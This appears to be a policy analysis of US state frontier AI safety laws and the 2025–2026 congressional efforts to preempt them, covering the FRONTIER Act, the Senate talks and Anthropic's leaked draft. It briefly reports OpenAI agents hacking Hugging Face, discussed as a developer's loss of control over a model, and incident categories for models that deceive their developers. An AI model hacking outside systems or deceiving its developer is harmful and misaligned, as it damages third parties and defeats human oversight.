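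Federal pressure may have discouraged some states. Dunne credited Trump's order with rolling back or narrowing AI laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The claim is hard to check, and Colorado's governor already wanted to change his state's law. The order may also have encouraged broader bills. The R Street Institute wrote that some states were combining frontier rules with child safety provisions to get around the order, because the White House had promised to spare laws that protect children.

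### A national standard or a ratchet?

Many observers think the three laws are turning into a national standard. State lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, according to Dougherty. Dunne expected many developers to follow the strictest common rules wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the European Union's privacy law. KPMG (2026) suggested the laws could become a "de facto" national standard.

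OpenAI welcomed that possibility. Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's policy team told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company proposed "reverse federalism" in June, its term for Congress writing the states' rules into federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a draft House bill released the same week closely followed the three laws.

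Illinois deliberately built on California's and New York's laws, but New York's law resembles California's only because Governor Hochul and the technology industry wanted it to. Dunne's description of the three laws as apparently "intentionally coordinated" is therefore only partly right.

Other people see a pattern in which each new state adds a duty and none removes one. California required frameworks, New York added a supervisory office and a shorter deadline, and Illinois added the audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants the next states to set standards for what an adequate framework must contain. Wisor would next have outside experts judge whether a model is ready for release.

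California and Virginia have also taken steps toward AI audits, though neither has required frontier developers to hire an auditor. In 2026, California created a registry of AI auditors and started work on standards for them, while Virginia ordered a study of licensing auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's new law prohibits unregistered companies from conducting AI audits, so a firm that Illinois would accept may also need to register in California before auditing a developer at its San Francisco office. Requirements like this could eventually create the duplication that companies fear.

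So far, successive state laws have become stricter only on reporting and supervision. Every attempt to limit which models a developer may release has failed, including SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

These two readings are compatible, because a common standard can become stricter over time. For a company, the important question is whether it can add new duties to its existing compliance work. It can add Illinois's audit, since the auditor examines a framework that laws elsewhere already require the developer to publish. A state that required a different kind of framework, or defined frontier models differently, would do more to create a patchwork than one that only required a second audit.

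The states have also tried to limit conflict with future federal rules. All three laws let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Illinois is stricter because the federal standards must also require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois act also prevents cities, including Chicago, from regulating frontier models.

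### Where companies do face a patchwork

The claim about small firms does not hold for the three frontier laws, which impose their most expensive duties only on companies above the revenue threshold. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model has no duties under any of them.

The patchwork claim is much stronger for chatbots. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold conversations designed to feel personal. Three are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found common themes, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI and responding properly when someone is in crisis, but also significant differences in which products the laws cover and what providers must do.

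According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), California added two requirements in September that no other state has: independent child safety audits and default limits on how long a child can chat. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) described the rules companies face as "increasingly fragmented".

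Advertising is another example. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, including in audio-only advertisements. New York has a similar law that excludes them. If the California bill becomes law, a company using an AI-generated performer in a radio advertisement will need a disclosure in Los Angeles but not in New York.

Companies can manage many of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, but this costs a small firm more, relative to its size, than it costs Google. CCIA's warning about fragmented rules is therefore reasonable for AI laws in general but weak for frontier laws, where three states have adopted nearly the same text.

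The federal bill that Trump's executive order called for would not have fixed this problem. It could have displaced the frontier laws, on which the states largely agree, while leaving many of the chatbot laws in place under its exemption for child safety.

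## Attempts in Congress to override state laws after the Senate vote

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws and put no federal rules in their place. Supporters of preemption kept trying but changed what they offered. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main House backers, proposed federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for preemption. New proposals after the November elections would have let states keep stricter laws. Congress had passed none of these measures by early December 2026.

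| Date | Proposal | Federal rules offered | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | None published | Unknown, since leaders published no clause |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations | A light national standard | At risk |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Largely overridden for three years |
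| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Similar duties, plus minimum standards and emergency orders | Main duties overridden with no end date |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, power to block models | Probably overridden |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Power to block models through a court | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act outline | A federal floor | Would survive |

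### The defence bill and the White House recommendations

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so members often try to attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the bill, and President Trump publicly urged them to. Some Republican governors objected, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had led the governors' letter against the moratorium. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill was not the right place for preemption and that leaders would look for another. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws nine days later.

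The defence bill would have faced the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which the budget bill had avoided. It was attractive because senators who disliked preemption might still have voted for the whole package, but adding preemption would have risked delaying a bill its leaders needed.

The executive order directed White House advisers to draft a law for Congress, and in March 2026 they published recommendations for a light national standard to replace state laws they considered burdensome. The recommendations contained no legal text, so it was unclear whether the standard would replace SB 53. However, the order had listed subjects on which the draft should spare state laws, such as child safety, and frontier safety was not on the list. The UC Davis Graduate School of Management expected Trump's plan for a national framework to face an "uphill battle", which was accurate for 2026.

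### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The draft was much closer to Obernolte's earlier view that Congress "can't preempt something with nothing" than the moratorium had been.

Its frontier rules largely followed those of California, New York and Illinois. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework. Frontier developers would have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Outside organisations licensed by the federal government would have audited the large companies and judged whether their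 precautions were adequate. None of the three state laws requires anyone to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate.

The draft also changed what counted as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft's definition did not require actual harm but left out cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers would therefore have had to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, unlike under SB 53.

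In return, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines development as what a developer does with a model before making it available, including testing it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. Much of a Californian safety framework describes this work, so California almost certainly could not have enforced SB 53's framework rule.

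Other parts of SB 53 had a better chance of surviving. The draft spared state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. Developers publish their transparency reports when they release a model, and many incidents happen later, so California could have argued that its reporting duties survived. The sponsors evidently disagreed. In a document quoted by Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office wrote that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

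The preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Without a renewal, the states would have regained their powers, and SB 53 would probably have become enforceable again, because preemption does not repeal a law. The federal section on outside audits would have expired on the same date.

Most observers were cautious about the draft's chances. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) predicted "a difficult path forward" and noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Ten days later, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the "best chance yet" for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

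Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a federal maximum. His group had begun advertising in Massachusetts that week to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify blocking state safeguards. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the AI commission of Trahan's fellow House Democrats had also criticised the draft as inadequate.

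Carson was right that the draft would have barred states from adding stricter rules on development for three years. But he had complained earlier that SB 53 lacked outside checks, which the draft would have supplied. How good this trade was depended partly on whether federal officials would enforce the new rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier part of their draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had announced two days earlier that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, called the hack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

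*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack, because its definitions made a developer's loss of control over a frontier model reportable whether or not anyone was injured. California had decided that SB 53 did not require a report, since nobody is known to have been injured. The federal bill also restored the category of deceptive models that the June draft had omitted.

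Its duties increased with a company's size:

| Company | Test, besides training a frontier model | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Safety framework and yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

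The bill's definition of a "large" developer covered a slightly different set of companies from SB 53's. A company that had $100 million in revenue over three years but spent $2 billion developing AI would have needed a federal safety framework, although its revenue would be far too low for California to require one. California would require a framework from a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $900 million on AI over three years, but the federal bill would not.

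SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. The FRONTIER Act would have directed a new federal official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Demanding requirements would have answered the complaint that a company could promise "essentially nothing" in its framework.

The licensed organisations would have had to report at least every six months on whether the largest companies' precautions were adequate. The bill's test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond a transparency law, but it requires a very difficult estimate. An assessor would have to weigh, for example, the value of faster drug discovery against a small chance of helping someone build a weapon.

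The secretary of commerce could also have suspended a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first, provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

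These emergency powers were probably not a response to the Hugging Face attack. The bill's text is timestamped 22 July, only a day after OpenAI's announcement, and its section on emergency orders is about 17 pages long.

The fines for ordinary violations were also larger than California's. A large developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could have owed $30 million, because each day counted separately. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation and does not specify how to count a violation that continues over several days.

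### Would SB 53 have survived the FRONTIER Act?

The new preemption clause would have barred states from adopting or enforcing laws that imposed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk.

California could have argued that SB 53's duties, in force since January, would not have been "new" when Congress passed the bill. But the sponsors apparently used "new" to mean additional to the federal duties, because their summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), says the clause was "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. A court would start with the words of the statute, but it would be odd for a clause aimed at SB 53 to leave that law's main duties alone, so those duties would probably have been unenforceable.

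SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably have survived, since the clause did not mention them and the FRONTIER Act had no equivalent. The plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, would probably have survived too. The clause also would not have overridden laws on child safety or laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could still have sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, as it did in November.

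The rewritten clause was less of a threat to some of California's other AI laws. Trahan's office had expected the June draft to override AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Under the July version, states could not require information about training "where the disclosure relates to" managing catastrophic risks. AB 2013 covers training data in general, so California could probably have kept it.

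But the FRONTIER Act was less favourable to states than the June draft in one important way, because its preemption had no end date. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, Congress would have had to pass another law before states could act again.

The bill could also have left a gap between state and federal rules, because its preemption clause had no delayed start date but developers had at least a year to publish a federal safety framework. If Trump had signed the bill on 1 October 2026, California could have lost the power to enforce its framework rule that day, while companies would have had until October 2027 to comply with the federal one. The sponsors could have closed this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

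The clause stopped states from imposing these obligations on any AI developer, even those whose models used too little computing power to fall under the FRONTIER Act. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If a small, specialised model had turned out to be dangerous, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, neither federal officials nor the states could have imposed these obligations on its developer without another act of Congress.

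Read literally, though, the clause did not stop a state from banning the release of a dangerous model, because a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The FRONTIER Act might have overridden SB 53's mild duties while still allowing the kind of ban that made SB 1047 so controversial. A developer could still have argued that such a ban conflicted with the new federal system, and a court might well have agreed.

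State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules by opting in to receive incident and audit reports and to sue for the federal fines. But when they sued over the rules on continuing assessments, they would have had to notify the Justice Department, which could have put the state's case on hold by bringing its own. The department had spent 2026 supporting companies against state AI laws, and a state that distrusted it for that reason could not have been sure of keeping control of its case.

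### Support for the rewrite

The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because it would have stopped even light state rules on transparency. It endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes statements from members of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", in a statement also republished by Capitol Releases. AVERI had an interest in the bill, which would make such audits compulsory, but it also praised the preemption clause after having had concerns about the June draft.

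The sponsors presented the bill as one that could become law. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called it "not perfect" and said Congress needed "a bill like this that can actually pass this Congress". But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no progress beyond its referral to two House committees on the day the sponsors introduced it. In early December, the bill had less than a month left to pass, because unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

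### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

By September, John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the 2025 moratorium, were negotiating a separate Senate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks.

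The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a duty of care that SB 53 does not impose. It would also have let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged its decision in federal court. The federal rules would have overridden state AI laws.

The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear exactly which state laws they meant to override. SB 53 would probably have been among them, because it regulates the same companies and risks. The negotiators also had not settled how much power to give the government or who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz said in September that his committee might hold a session to consider legislation, although he had cancelled an earlier one before the August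 recess to concentrate on child safety.

The talks worried groups that wanted states to keep their powers. On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states could exceed. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Public Knowledge, which had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, also signed, so it was apparently willing to accept limited preemption but did not prefer it.

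On 28 September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) predicted that neither Congress nor Trump was likely to act on AI's dangers before the midterms, and that Congress could plausibly pass at most a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs by then. As predicted, Congress passed no frontier AI law before the elections.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have let the secretary of commerce issue an order first and defend it later. Anthropic's draft also did not require outside evaluators to be licensed.

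The draft would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called its wording on this "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so the leaked version does not reliably show what the company wanted for SB 53. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and opposed the 2025 moratorium, but it had always preferred federal rules to state ones. The leak showed that it would accept some preemption to get them.

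### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. From January they will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor, so Cruz will lose control of the committee his earlier attempts went through. Senate Republicans can still filibuster bills, and Trump can still veto them.

Within weeks, Trahan revised her proposal to make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which took the same approach (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

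SB 53 would survive if federal law set only minimum requirements. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a developer could meet both that deadline and California's 15-day deadline with one report. New York could keep its power to demand more information, and Illinois could keep its audits. Federal law would override only the state rules that conflicted with it.

However, the SAFE AI Act was still only an outline, and courts apply a statute's wording rather than its sponsors' description of it. A bill described as setting a floor can still contain a clause that overrides state laws on particular subjects.

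Smith reported a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the elections. Some investors may have sold because they expected stricter AI rules, but the result also affected the outlook for data centres and much else. The sell-off is therefore weak evidence of how likely investors thought preemption was, and no evidence of which state laws they expected to survive.

### Why did the attempts fail?

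Republicans held 53 Senate seats in this Congress, so a preemption bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party to overcome a filibuster. This best explains why Republicans began to offer federal rules, since preemption alone had no realistic chance of passing the Senate once senators had removed the moratorium from the budget bill. The House never voted on the FRONTIER Act, however, so the filibuster did not defeat it directly.

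Republican opposition mattered most in 2025, when governors and senators objected first to the moratorium and then to using the defence bill. It explains less of what happened in 2026. Three House Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act, Thune and Cruz were negotiating in the Senate, and Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the 2025 compromise, had proposed a national AI framework. By then, Republicans were divided mainly over what they would accept in exchange for overriding state laws. The White House's dislike of strict requirements limited how much they could offer Democrats.

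Public opinion made preemption riskier to support, but its effect is hard to separate from that of campaigns by organised groups. Trahan faced strong criticism over preemption even before she published her draft. She narrowed the draft in July and reversed its basic approach in November. Her changes suggest that the pressure worked on at least one important legislator, but they do not show that many voters had followed the argument.

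Critics rejected the June draft before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the summer's AI incidents cannot explain that draft's problems. But the incidents did mean that a deal would need stronger terms. By September, the coalition writing to the Senate was citing "multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason for binding standards, and senators were discussing a power to block models. The incidents also gave both parties a reason to want federal rules. Still, they probably made it impossible to pass a bill with weak duties, and a stronger bill probably remained hard to pass.

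The elections then reduced the Democrats' incentive to settle, because those who disliked the terms available in November could wait two months for a Congress in which their party would write the first draft. Preemption failed in 2026 mostly because its supporters needed Democratic votes and could not agree before the election on what to offer in exchange.

### Forecasts for 2027

The new Congress's term begins on 3 January 2027, so these forecasts are not yet tested:

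| Forecast | Made by | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| State AI rules will keep differing after the midterms | Smith, December 2026 | New state laws with different duties, or a federal law that overrides them |
| A federal standard could follow | Smith, December 2026 | Congress passes national rules and Trump signs them |
| Congress could oversee AI more strictly, and the US could work more closely with Europe | Smith, December 2026 | Investigations and hearings, or shared standards |
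| States will probably keep trying different approaches to AI development and use | Future of Privacy Forum, June 2026 | The bills that states pass in their 2027 sessions |
| 34% chance that a broad moratorium takes effect by the end of 2029 | Five traders on Manifold | A federal ban on most state AI regulation |

Smith's forecast of a federal standard uses the word "could", so it allows for either outcome. The main obstacle has also changed since 2026, when a bill that overrode state laws needed Democratic votes in the Senate. A Democratic bill that leaves those laws in place will need Republican votes there in 2027. It will also need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to get rid of the state laws, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The RAISE Act and most of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress's term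 begins.
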